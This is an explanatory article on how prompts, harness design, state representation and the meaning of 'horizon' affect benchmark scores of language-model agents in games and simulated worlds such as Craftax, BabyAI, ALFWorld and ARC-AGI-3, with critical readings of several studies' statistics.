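# How prompts, state representation and planning horizon affect the scores of language-model agents in games and simulated worlds

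## How a language-model agent is tested in a game or simulated world

A language-model agent is a language model joined to a program, called the harness, that lets it act. The model takes in text, and in many current systems images, and produces text. The harness sends the model a description of the situation and carries out whatever action the reply names. Researchers test such agents in an environment, which can be anything that accepts an action and returns a new situation, such as a video game, a maze or a simulated kitchen. An episode is one complete attempt, which ends when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of allowed steps. A benchmark score is normally an average over many episodes.

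Researchers tested agents in games long before language models existed. In 2013 the Arcade Learning Environment put Atari games behind a single interface, and for the next decade researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) compared their methods on games like those, as well as on Go and StarCraft II. Games are useful for experiments because a computer can reset them, replay them exactly and score them without a human judge. Those earlier agents typically took in pixels or board positions and output moves. To test a language model, researchers have to decide how to describe the situation in words, what instructions to include, how much of the past to repeat and how to convert the model's text into a move. Each of these decisions can change the score, sometimes by as much as switching models does.

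### One turn of play

Craftax is a survival game that Matthews and colleagues released in 2024. The player starts on the surface of a nine-floor world and has to gather materials, make tools, stay alive and find the way down. It is a convenient example because *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), a suite of more than 360 game tasks for language models, prints the game's opening state in full.

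The player stands in the middle of a visible area 11 cells wide and 9 high. The game's own text display lists all 99 cells by their position relative to the player, with x increasing to the right and y increasing downward. The cell at x = 0, y = −1, directly above the player, contains a tree. A separate line gives the player's direction as up, so the player is facing that tree. Four more trees are two or three cells to the left. Water begins four cells to the right, there is coal in the top right corner, and there is lava near the left edge. Health, food, drink, energy and mana are all 9, and the inventory is empty.

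This description is the observation. The full state is much larger and includes the terrain outside the window and the eight floors below, none of which the model receives.

Next the harness builds a prompt. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried two harnesses on Craftax. The simpler one, Basic, combines the rules of the game, a note on how to read the map, the required reply format, the last eight observations with the actions that followed them, and the current view. Both harnesses showed the 99 cells as a grid of symbols with a legend, which carries nearly the same information as the list. On the first turn, there are no earlier observations or actions to include.

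The model can then reason at any length before ending its reply with one action inside a pair of tags. To collect wood, for example, it names the action for using whatever is directly ahead. The harness extracts the action from the tags and passes it to the game. The game applies its rules, raises the wood count from 0 to 1, advances the clock by one step, and returns a new observation with any reward. Then the loop repeats. The longest run that Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe in detail, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, lasted 2,304 steps.

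An agent can waste a turn for reasons that have little to do with its judgment. If the model writes "chop the tree" and that isn't in the game's list of actions, GlyphBench counts the reply as invalid and the agent loses that turn. The final score doesn't distinguish this from a bad decision.

The second harness, Guided Memory, builds a very different prompt from the same opening state. It adds an extended game guide with advice for the current floor, such as to stop collecting and head for the ladder once the player has a stone pickaxe, a stone sword, at least four spare pieces of wood and safe levels of food, drink and energy. It also keeps a six-section scratchpad and a database of landmarks, and updates both with a separate model call every five steps or after an important event. The people who wrote the guide have therefore already done some of the planning for the model.

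### The formal picture

The standard mathematical description of such a game is a partially observable decision process. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$. An observation rule $O_e$, where $e$ stands for the task, produces the observation $o_t$ from that state. The agent chooses an action $a_t$. A transition rule $P_e$ then determines the next state, possibly randomly, and the environment gives a reward $r_t$, which may be zero. "Partially observable" means that $o_t$ is not enough to determine $s_t$. For example, two different states can look identical through an 11-by-9 window. The agent should therefore base its choice on the whole interaction history $h_t$, which is everything it has observed and done so far.

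A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Creus Castanyer and colleagues write the policy of a language-model agent as

$$\pi_{\theta,\eta}(a_t \mid h_t),$$

the probability of taking action $a_t$ after history $h_t$. It has two subscripts. The first, $\theta$, stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. The second, $\eta$, stands for the harness. The quantity that both of them determine is the expected total reward over a collection of tasks,

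$$J(\theta,\eta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{T-1}\,\right].$$

$J$ is the average total reward the policy earns in one episode of $T$ steps, taken over the tasks in the collection and over the chance involved in playing them. When a benchmark scores by total reward, its published score estimates $J$. Other benchmarks measure success or efficiency instead of total reward, but still average over tasks and chance in the same way.

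This notation has no term for the score of $\theta$ alone, because a bare language model has no policy in Craftax. The model outputs text and Craftax accepts only actions, so something has to translate in both directions, and the translation affects what happens. The official leaderboard in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) has a small harness, even though the paper announced that it would use none. The system prompt printed in the paper includes a parsing rule, that the last action in the model's reply is the one that counts, and a memory rule, that the whole reply will carry over to the next turn. Both rules belong to $\eta$ as the term is used here.

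Research groups define $\eta$ differently. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026), a benchmark of 37 grid-world tasks, includes the system prompt, the formatting of the observation, the handling of history, the way the prompt elicits reasoning, and the parsing of the action. GlyphBench treats the rendering of the map as part of the task, under the observation rule $O_e$, whereas in Agentick the environment produces five renderings of every state and the harness picks one. Two teams can therefore report results on "the same environment" while their models receive quite different inputs. The formula also has no separate symbol for reasoning effort, the setting on many current models that controls how much they reason before answering. This setting is neither a trained parameter nor, strictly, part of the program around the model, but it changes the policy, so papers need to report it with the score.

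Results from Agentick show how much $\eta$ can matter. Its two built-in harnesses both show the model only the current observation, but one demands a single action number with no reasoning, while the other asks for a short piece of reasoning first. Language models with no extra training scored 3 to 10 times higher with the second. Which harness works better may also depend on the model. In Craftax, Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra did better with Guided Memory, while GPT-5.6 Luna had a higher average score with Basic, though five episodes per condition is weak evidence about either model.

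### Four environments

Four test beds come up again and again in this literature, and they ask for rather different things.

ALFWorld (2020) simulates a household in text. The agent reads which cupboards, tables and appliances are around it. It completes a chore, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge, by typing short commands to walk around and to open, take, heat or clean objects. Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld as a text counterpart to ALFRED, a set of chores in a three-dimensional simulated home.

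EmbodiedBench, from 2025, shows the agent images of the home, so the agent must work out from them what ALFWorld describes in text. For household chores, the agent picks from high-level skills such as finding or picking up an object. The benchmark also tests navigation and control of a robot arm, where the agent has to specify small movements.

BALROG, which Paglieri and colleagues introduced in late 2024, gives six existing games text and image interfaces. BabyAI gives the agent short tasks in a grid of rooms. Crafter is the survival game on which Craftax is based, TextWorld generates text adventures, and Baba Is AI is a puzzle in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. MiniHack and NetHack are dungeon games, and NetHack is very large. BALROG scores the agent's progress through each game as a percentage. GPT-6 Astra recently averaged 65% on MiniHack with BALROG's original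 display and 85% when Creus Castanyer and colleagues redrew the map.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests agents in games without giving them the rules. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but it is not told what these actions do or what counts as winning. The designers also excluded letters, numbers, familiar pictures and resemblances to existing games, so a model cannot rely on what it has read, as it can in a well-documented game like NetHack. There are 135 environments, 25 of them public. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), credits each solved level according to how few actions the agent needed compared with people.

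When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model on its official leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's September report on an earlier model, found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which is evidence that the high scores don't come from brute force.

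The list gives one score per model without naming the harness used. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, but 70.3% with ARC Prize's minimal harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the minimal harness with 81.2%. The order of the two models depends on the harness, so calling either "the best model on ARC-AGI-3" is incomplete without naming the harness.

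### What "horizon" can mean

Papers on agents often use the term "long horizon", and "horizon" can refer to at least three quantities. *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robot arms, includes an example that involves all of them. A robot has to refill a kettle, which takes about nine subtasks, from finding and grasping a cup, through filling it at the tap, to pouring the water and closing the lid.

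The task horizon is the number of dependent steps a task requires. Steps are dependent when later ones rely on earlier ones, as when the robot cannot pour from a cup it failed to fill. The number also depends on what counts as a step. The kettle task takes nine steps if one counts subtasks and far more if one counts arm movements. One practical way to estimate a task horizon is to count the actions competent players use. In one ARC-AGI-3 environment, the first level takes fewer than 5 actions and the sixth takes 50.

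The number of steps a task needs is easily confused with the cap on episode length and with the length of the episodes an agent actually played. Agentick sets caps from 20 to 800 steps, but a task may need only a fraction of its cap. The length of played episodes depends on the agent as well as the task. On the same 303 GlyphBench tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B averaged 72.8 turns per episode, while the larger Qwen3.8-27B averaged 23.9 and scored higher.

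Horizon can also mean the length of the record the model must carry from turn to turn, which depends on both the task and the harness. A harness that kept every Craftax observation in the coordinate format, which has 99 cell entries, would accumulate 228,096 entries over a run of 2,304 steps. In contrast, Liu and colleagues' planning model receives only the current camera image and a line or two of text stating which subtasks are done and which remain, so the record stays short however long the job runs. Even a ten-step task can require the model to remember a colour that appeared only once, at the start.

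The last meaning is plan length, the number of future actions the model commits to in one reply. Both Craftax harnesses use a plan length of one, so a 50-step level takes fifty replies. A harness that accepted ten actions at a time would need only five, giving the model five chances to detect a problem. A model can also write out a longer plan than it commits to. Liu and colleagues' system predicts all the remaining subtasks each time it consults the planning model, but acts on them only briefly before observing the scene again and making a new prediction. If the robot drops the cup, the new prediction still includes grasping it.

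A claim that a model "fails at long horizons" could refer to any of three problems. The model might lose track of a long chain of dependent steps, lack access to an observation from two hundred turns earlier, or have committed to a ten-move plan that was already wrong by the third move. The first problem may require a better model, but changing the harness can fix much of the other two.

### The choices that can move a score

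Whoever builds the harness or interface makes most of the choices below, but the last three are mainly up to the designers of the benchmark or experiment. A different scoring rule can change the published score even when the agent makes the same moves.

| Design choice | Settings found in practice |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A bare statement that the goal is to win; a long guide with advice for the current floor |
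| State representation | A list of coordinates; a grid of symbols; an image |
| Action format | A number; a named action inside tags; code that issues moves |
| Memory | The current observation only; the last eight turns; a scratchpad with landmarks |
| Reasoning | An immediate answer; reasoning first, at low or high effort |
| Plan length | One action per reply; a sequence of actions |
| Step budget | 512 steps for every task; five times the human baseline for each level |
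| Scoring rule | Share of the available reward; success or failure; number of actions compared with people |
| Episodes and seeds | Five episodes per condition; 25 matched seeds per task |

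## Instructions, examples and hints in the prompt

The prompt is the easiest part of an agent test to change, because a researcher only has to edit text. Readers can also easily overlook it, because most benchmark tables list model names and scores, while the prompt appears in an appendix.

*Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) reprints BALROG's standard prompt for BabyAI word for word. The prompt starts with the mission, such as picking up a blue key. It then lists six actions (turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop, and toggle, which opens doors) with a few words on each, and adds two tips. It leaves out nearly all the rules, including where a player must stand to complete a mission.

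Longer prompts add some mix of rules, worked examples, strategy advice and a request to reason. Rules tell the agent what an action does, so it doesn't have to find out by trial. A worked example is a transcript of somebody solving a similar task. It shows the exact form of the commands and one approach to the task, which the model may copy where it doesn't fit. Strategy advice, such as keeping the largest tile in a corner in the number puzzle 2048, gives the agent a skill that the prompt's author already had. A request to reason adds no facts about the game, but it can raise the score severalfold, as it did in Agentick.

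Even a plain list of actions can mislead an agent. BALROG's prompt defines "pick up" as taking the object "below you", but in BabyAI the agent picks up whatever is directly in front of it. One of the tips also wrongly recommends "toggle" for an object the agent wants to pick up.

### Rewording versus adding information

Papers that call agents "sensitive to the prompt" often don't separate the effect of rewording a prompt from the effect of adding information to it. If a researcher changes a BabyAI mission from "put the grey ball next to the grey box" to "place the grey ball beside the grey box", the information is the same, so a large change in score would mean that the model is brittle. If the researcher instead adds a sentence explaining that a dropped object lands in the cell ahead of the player, a higher score would mean that the old prompt was incomplete. It wouldn't be evidence of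 brittleness, because a person new to the game would also play better with that sentence.

*Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, gives a definition for the case where only the wording changes. Let $S_t(\ell)$ be the success rate on task $t$ under instruction $\ell$, over a fixed set of scenes. Let $\ell_t$ be the standard instruction and $L_t$ the set of rewordings that keep the goal the same. The headroom of the task is

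$$\max_{\ell \in L_t} S_t(\ell) - S_t(\ell_t),$$

the most that anyone could gain by rewording alone. Measured headroom tends to come out too large, because the maximum picks whichever wording was lucky. If ten wordings all had a true success rate of 50% and each got 20 episodes, the best would still appear to beat the standard one by about 17 points on average.

Evidence on the effect of rewording alone is limited. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most robustness studies of multi-step agents vary the prompt template or the action interface but not the phrasing of the task. This gap matters because an agent that misreads its instruction at the start can carry the mistake through every later move. The paper tests 29 types of paraphrase on five prompted models and on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

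*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that rewording the prompt had little effect on how GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 played social dilemmas, games in which a player can gain by acting selfishly. It tested three paraphrases of the prompt for each of two set-ups. Averaged over five seeds, payoffs changed by 2.1 percentage points and the measure of moral behaviour by 1.8. Rewording probably matters more in games where the agent has to explore a map or find objects, which these games don't require.

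*Read and Ignore* (2026) has more mixed results from small models working without a set goal on files from simulated public services. Llama-3.1-8B produced some piece of work in 53% of runs under the original prompt and in 80% to 100% under two rewordings with the same meaning, though with only ten runs per wording. Under every wording, it still kept producing documents and did not stop by itself.

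### Worked examples

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a language model transcripts in which a person's thoughts are interspersed with actions and observations, so that the model would continue in the same style. ReAct became a standard way to build agents. For ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues wrote three transcripts for each of the six types of household chore. Each prompt contained two of the three, which made six possible prompts, counting different orders separately. They ran all six with Google's PaLM-540B on 134 games. The success rate averaged 57% and ranged from 48% to 71%.

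All six trials used the same model and method, and the model always chose its most probable next word, so chance in sampling can explain little of the 23-point spread. The spread comes from which two transcripts the prompt contained and their order. The transcripts differ slightly in information as well as wording, but a person learning the chores would do about as well with any two of them.

The spread between trials also affects the paper's headline result. The abstract reports a 34-point lead on ALFWorld, which is the gap between the best ReAct trial (71%) and the best of eight runs (37%) of BUTLER, a trained agent. The average ReAct trial led that BUTLER run by only 20 points.

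Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested which part of the ReAct prompt is responsible for the agent's performance. They kept the chores and the simulator the same and edited only the worked examples. Some edits moved or replaced the thoughts, and others changed how closely the example chores resembled the chore the agent had to do. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Instruct on 134 games, but ran GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on only 60 to save money. The table gives success rates in percent.

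| Change to the worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the ReAct prompt) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts at the start, without specific objects or places | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Stock phrase with no task content in place of thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
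| Steps within the thoughts in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failed actions, with no advice on what to do next | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions, with an explanation of each failure | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Different goal location, plus some useless repeated actions | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
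| One example of each of the six chores | 32 | too long for the model | 23.3 | 50 |
| One of the two examples from another chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

With 60 games per prompt, a difference between two prompts must be roughly 18 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance, so many of the gaps in the GPT-4 and Opus columns could easily be chance. The drops in the bottom row are unlikely to be. Opus fell from 34 successes in 60 games to 4, GPT-4 fell from 14 to none, and both GPT-3.5 models also fell sharply.

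Verma and colleagues also concluded that the content of the thoughts has very little influence. That fits the results for the GPT models, which did about as well or better with a meaningless stock phrase, but not those for Opus, the strongest model on the standard prompt, which fell from 34 successes to 18.

Reversing the steps within the thoughts comes closest to a pure rewording, and it changed no model's score by more than 7 points. The synonym test is harder to interpret because its examples used "cupboard" where the game still used "cabinet", so an agent that copied the word from the example would have typed a command the game doesn't accept. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell almost to zero in this test, while GPT-3.5 Instruct's was unaffected.

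Verma and colleagues inferred from the collapse in the bottom row that these agents were not reasoning about the chore. They argued that the model retrieves the pattern of a similar example and fills in new names. Missing commands could also explain the collapse. ReAct's prompt introduces the examples with a single line and doesn't list the commands, so the model has to learn them from the examples. In the test with both examples from another chore, an agent that had to put an object somewhere saw only examples of examining objects, and may never have seen the command it needed.

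Two further tests with GPT-3.5 Instruct suggest that the model was retrieving solutions from similar examples, not just learning the commands from them. When the task was to put away two objects and the examples showed how to put away one, success fell from 52% to 9%. When the task was to put an object somewhere and the examples showed how to heat food, which includes putting it in a microwave, success fell from 18% to 0%. The examples contained the necessary commands in both tests.

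Newer models don't depend on matching examples in this way. In tests by Fernandes and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model by current standards, completed over 90% of BabyAI's pick-up missions with no worked examples in the prompt. The best models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, where they get neither examples nor rules. So the broad claim that agents only appear to reason because they were given a near-identical case no longer holds. A current model given two ill-chosen examples might still imitate them and score worse, and repeating the bottom row's test on current models would be an easy way to find out.

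### What a guide adds

Fernandes and colleagues tested how adding information to the prompt affects GPT-OSS-20B's performance on the five kinds of BabyAI mission in BALROG: going to an object, picking one up, opening a door, picking up one object and then going to another, and placing one object next to another (PutNext). The plain prompts contain little beyond the mission, the action list and a couple of tips. The guided prompts add the condition for completing each kind of mission, advice on exploring, a warning that the agent sees only part of the room, and a correct description of each action. For each condition, the group ran 120 episodes per kind of mission, using six sampling seeds for each of 20 room layouts.

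They also compared BALROG's agent with their own split agent. BALROG's agent makes one model call per turn and sees either the last step or the last 16. The split agent makes two calls, one to describe what matters in the scene and one to choose an action from that description. It carries forward only its latest plan and action. The table shows average success rates in percent before any optimisation.

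| Mission | BALROG agent, plain, 1 step | BALROG agent, plain, 16 steps | BALROG agent, guided, 1 step | BALROG agent, guided, 16 steps | Split agent, plain | Split agent, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | 81 | 80 | 96 | 94 | 95 | 100 |
| Pick up | 3 | 17 | 82 | 81 | 94 | 96 |
| Open | 4 | 21 | 48 | 57 | 49 | 54 |
| Pick up, then go to | 4 | 29 | 62 | 61 | 51 | 69 |
| PutNext | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
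| Average | 18.5 | 29.3 | 57.7 | 58.5 | 59.8 | 65.5 |

With 16 steps of history, the guide doubled the BALROG agent's average from 29.3% to 58.5%. Extending the history from 1 step to 16 added about 11 points with the plain prompt but less than one with the guided prompt. The longer history probably helped more with the plain prompt because the agent could use the results of its recent actions to work out some of the rules that the guide already provides.

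The largest gap is on the pick-up missions, and BALROG's mistaken line about objects "below you" probably explains much of it. The split agent's plain prompt is almost as bare but correctly says "in front of you", and that agent reached 94%. The two agents differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Still, editing only the prompt later raised the BALROG agent's score on these missions from 17% to 74%. Every model tested with this prompt received the same wrong description.

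Scores vary between sampling seeds, so part of an apparent prompt effect could be luck. On the door missions, the split agent with the plain prompt scored 30%, 65%, 50%, 50%, 35% and 65% with the six seeds, on the same 20 layouts each time. A researcher who ran one seed for each of two prompts could easily mistake a 35-point chance difference for an effect of wording. The guide's average gain of 29 points is much too large to be luck, since it is based on 600 episodes per condition.

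The group then had language models improve the prompts. In one call, a model read transcripts of play and listed faults in order of severity. In another, a model rewrote the prompt to fix a fault. The program normally kept the new version only if it raised the score on test episodes, including 20 layouts set aside for this purpose. The models that proposed and wrote the changes had a description of the game's physics that the playing agent never saw, so optimisation was partly a way of passing rules to the agent.

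On PutNext, the success rate of the split agent with the guided prompt rose from 8.3% to 72.5%, and to 77.5% under a looser acceptance rule. The only substantive change in the 72.5% prompt was a three-sentence passage explaining that the agent should face the target from two cells away, so that the object it drops lands in the empty cell between them. In a separate run, the optimiser expressed the same rule in terms of which way to face, and that prompt scored 70.0%. The agent badly needed this positioning rule, but its wording made little difference. When the optimiser in the separate run kept editing without any test for improvement, it added two sentences that contradict each other about whether to face the target when dropping, and success fell to 8.3%.

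The abstract compares the 72.5% with the BALROG agent's 0% on the same model, but the two agents differ in both architecture and prompt. The new passage accounts for about 64 points within the split agent, but its effect on the BALROG agent is unknown. The optimised BALROG agent stayed near zero on PutNext, but its optimisation started from the plain prompt, and the split agent never got above 13.3% from a plain start either. Adding the three sentences to the BALROG agent's guided prompt and running it again would test whether they help that agent too.

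### Standard prompts and famous games

In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tried to eliminate prompt effects from a benchmark. They tested 13 models on six well-known games: Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Candy Crush, 2048 and the courtroom story Ace Attorney. An earlier version of the paper (2025) gives the method in detail.

To see how much prompts matter, the group had two computer science graduate students each write a prompt for 2048. Both prompts contain the rules, the four moves and similar advice, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of wording. An optimiser from the software package DSPy then produced improved versions of each. The table shows average points over three runs, with standard deviations.

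| Model | Student prompt 1 | Student prompt 2 | Difference | Optimised prompt 1 | Optimised prompt 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,697 ± 548 | 1,479 ± 440 | 219 | 1,746 ± 518 | 1,601 ± 174 | 145 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,624 ± 466 | 2,235 ± 862 | 389 | 2,786 ± 290 | 2,928 ± 318 | 142 |
| o4-mini | 4,432 ± 1,096 | 3,680 ± 963 | 752 | 3,851 ± 864 | 4,320 ± 700 | 469 |

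Hu and colleagues report that optimisation cut the difference between prompts by 33.8% to 63.5%, but three runs per prompt are too few to support that. In every row, the difference between the two student prompts is smaller than the standard deviation for either one, although the paper cites these same results as evidence that prompts can differ by more than one standard deviation. The students' prompts may have been equally good from the start, with no real difference to reduce.

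The optimiser produces one shared prompt for each game. Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each guide a search of up to 20 steps. Every target model then plays with each resulting prompt, and the program keeps the prompt with the highest average score.

The benchmark's harness has two other parts that researchers can switch on or off. For the grid games, the perception module replaces the screenshot with a text table of objects and coordinates. The memory module keeps recent states and actions and adds written reflections on past mistakes. Without the harness, 40% of the runs by models that accept images failed to beat random play. With it, 86.7% of runs did beat random play. The two modules help in different games:

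- In Sokoban, o4-mini rose from 1.3 to 5.3 with perception and gained nothing from memory.
- In 2048, GPT-4o rose from 70.4 to 107.0 with memory and only to 73.3 with perception. Random play scores 100.4 on this scale.

Across ten models, the full harness raised the average score in all six games. The gain in Candy Crush is statistically strong (p = 0.002). The gains in four other games are significant at the 5% level, three of them only barely, and the gain in Super Mario Bros. is not significant. *lmgame-Bench* uses o3 to write the reflections for every model, and to describe the screen in Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney. This complicates comparisons between models, because a weaker model's score with the harness depends partly on o3's work.

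A model may already know things about a well-known game that the prompt leaves out. For Ace Attorney, the group asked 11 models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases from memory, and measured how closely the text matched the real script. Models that matched it better also scored higher in the game (a correlation of 0.77). The researchers then replaced names with labels such as "Evidence A", paraphrased the text, told the models to forget the game and required an explanation for each action. For the six models tested after these changes, the correlation was 0.62, down from 0.87 before. It was no longer statistically significant, and the paper concludes that it had disappeared, but with only six models even a fairly strong correlation can miss significance. The changes probably reduced reliance on memory, but these results don't show that they eliminated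 it.

Researchers shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level of Super Mario Bros. and asked six models to restore the order. The best model placed 31% of frames correctly, compared with 9% for guessing. Accuracy on this task did not significantly predict game scores.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextAtari*, varied prior knowledge on purpose. They turned 23 Atari games into text by reading the positions of objects from the console's memory, and compared four conditions:

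- Basic: a short description of the game, the legal actions and the current observation.
- Obscured: the same, but with words such as "ghost" and "ball" in the observation replaced by "item".
- Manual: Basic plus a summary of the game's manual, at most 300 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).
- Reference: Basic plus a 400-token extract from the play of a trained agent at or above average human level.

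Three small open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, played 1,000 steps per run with five seeds. The manual and the expert extract helped most reliably, with average gains of more than 100%. But the agents scored below 10% of human level in over 90% of scenarios, so a doubling might mean a rise from 3% to 6%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or for reflection after each episode helped in some games but not in others.

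The Obscured condition removes information as well as changing the wording. If a ghost and a pellet both become "item", the agent loses a distinction it needs, and a person would play worse without it too. The opening description of the game is also unchanged, so a model could still recognise Pac-Man and recall how it works. A cleaner test would give each kind of object its own made-up name and disguise the description too.

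### Whether one prompt is fair to every model

A prompt that somebody developed while watching one model play may suit that model better than its rivals, so the comparison can be biased even if every model receives the same text. The ALFWorld results from Verma and colleagues suggest how much the choice of examples can change the gap between two models. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 33 points with ReAct's own examples, but GPT-4 led by 7 points with examples of the shortest possible solutions. A 7-point lead on 60 games could be due to chance, but a 40-point change in the gap is unlikely to be.

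One option is to fix a single prompt in advance and accept its effect on the scores. This takes little work, is easy to repeat, and resembles how people use a model when they don't tune their prompts. But a fixed prompt can favor some models over others, as BALROG's mistake shows. A model that follows the mistaken description literally will fail, while one that tries something else after the first failure may recover. Recovering from a wrong description may be a useful skill to measure, but a score on "picking up objects" shouldn't depend on it without anyone noticing.

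The shared prompt in lmgame-Bench is a compromise chosen with every target model in mind, but it can still disadvantage a model with unusual needs. If the average uses raw game points, the strongest players also influence the choice more, because a 10% improvement in 2048 adds more points for o4-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Another option is to tune a separate prompt for each model, using the same optimiser, number of attempts and practice episodes, and then score each model on fresh episodes. This is a better guide to what a model can do with good instructions, but scores can still vary widely when the budget is equal. Fernandes and colleagues gave the split agent 20 rounds of optimisation on PutNext, using the same model each time. Starting from the guided prompt, the agent's final score ranged from 8.3% to 77.5% depending on the rule for accepting edits. If those two scores had come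 from different models, most readers would have attributed the gap to ability. A fair comparison would need several optimisation runs per model, and the tuned prompts should be public so that others can check whether the optimiser improved the wording or supplied part of the solution.

Researchers can also write several prompts with the same information before seeing any results, run every model on all of them, and publish the average, best and worst scores, as Yao and colleagues did for ReAct in 2022. If one model wins under every prompt, the choice among those prompts can't explain its lead, but if the order changes, the ranking depends on the prompt. This need not require more episodes, since 120 episodes on one prompt can be split into 20 on each of six. The average is the figure to compare, because the best of six scores benefits from luck. A team that compares best scores after trying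 twenty prompts for its own model and one for a competitor's will nearly always find a prompt that wins.

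## How the state of the world is shown to the model

A person playing Craftax sees a picture, while a language model may receive the same situation as a list of coordinates, a grid of symbols, a few sentences or an image. This state representation can lower the model's score by making a fact hard to find or by leaving it out. Studies that compare formats often do not separate these two effects.

### One scene in three formats

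Take the opening state of Craftax again, but only a block around the player that is five columns wide and three rows high, with three of the columns to the player's left. In the style of the game's own text display, this scene is a list of 15 cells, with y increasing downward:

(−3, −1) tree; (−2, −1) tree; (−1, −1) grass; (0, −1) tree; (1, −1) grass; (−3, 0) grass; (−2, 0) grass; (−1, 0) grass; (0, 0) grass; (1, 0) grass; (−3, 1) grass; (−2, 1) tree; (−1, 1) grass; (0, 1) grass; (1, 1) grass. Direction: up.

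As a grid with a legend, it looks like this:

```
♣ ♣ · ♣ ·
· · · ↑ ·
· ♣ · · ·

♣ tree    · grass or path    ↑ you, facing up
```

An image of the scene would show a small figure on grass, facing a tree in the square above. Two more trees would stand side by side to the upper left, and another to the lower left.

These formats differ in how easily the model can tell what is next to what. With the list, it has to compare coordinates. The grid puts horizontal neighbours side by side, but a language model takes in text as a sequence, so vertical neighbours are a whole row apart. In the full Craftax view, which is 11 cells wide, the tree directly ahead of the player comes 11 symbols before the player. An image keeps neighbours next to each other in both directions.

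The list is best for identifying objects, because it names each one. With the grid, the model has to look up symbols in the legend, and with the image it has to recognise small drawings. The list can also name both a creature and the ground beneath it. The grid has room for only one character per cell, so the creature's symbol replaces the ground's.

Images save tokens on large grids but not on small ones, because text uses more tokens as the number of cells grows, while an image's token count depends on its resolution. A list takes several tokens per cell, and a text grid takes about one. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts a 64-by-64 grid from ARC-AGI-3 at roughly 4,000 tokens as text but only about 308 as an image 512 pixels wide. At one token per cell, the 99-cell Craftax view would take about 100 tokens as a text grid, fewer than that image.

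### Form and information

Two formats carry the same information if a program could convert each into the other without access to the game. More exactly, let $f(s)$ and $g(s)$ be the observations that two formats produce from the state $s$. They carry the same information if, for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$f(s) = f(s') \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g(s) = g(s').$$

If two formats give a model the same facts but it scores differently with them, the cause must be their form, meaning how much work it takes to extract the facts. If one format leaves out a fact, that omission may be the cause.

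The Craftax grid and list fail the condition in both directions. The grid uses the same symbol for grass and path, so two states that differ only in that respect give the same grid but different lists. The status lines beside the grid include the player's absolute position on the map (row 24, column 24 at the start), but the list gives only positions relative to the player, so identical clearings in different parts of the world produce the same list.

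The gap is wider in Agentick. Creus Castanyer, Castro and Berseth, who built the benchmark, show one state of a key-and-door puzzle in all five of its formats. The player stands near the left edge of a walled grid of 11 by 11 cells. The text grid shows every wall, but the sentence version mentions none and reduces each object's position to a single direction and a number of steps. The goal is eight cells to the right of the player and three down, but the sentence version says it is to the player's right, 11 steps away. An agent that took this literally would look for the goal outside the room. The researchers acknowledge that the formats do not give equal information, and mention that the slanted three-dimensional view can hide some tiles.

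### Lists, grids and pixels in Craftax

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared the three Craftax formats on three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol). Each model used the Guided Memory harness at high reasoning effort and played five episodes per format on the same five seeds. Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the grid of symbols, 3.7% with pixels and 0.3% with the coordinate list. The grid also gave the highest average for Luna and Terra.

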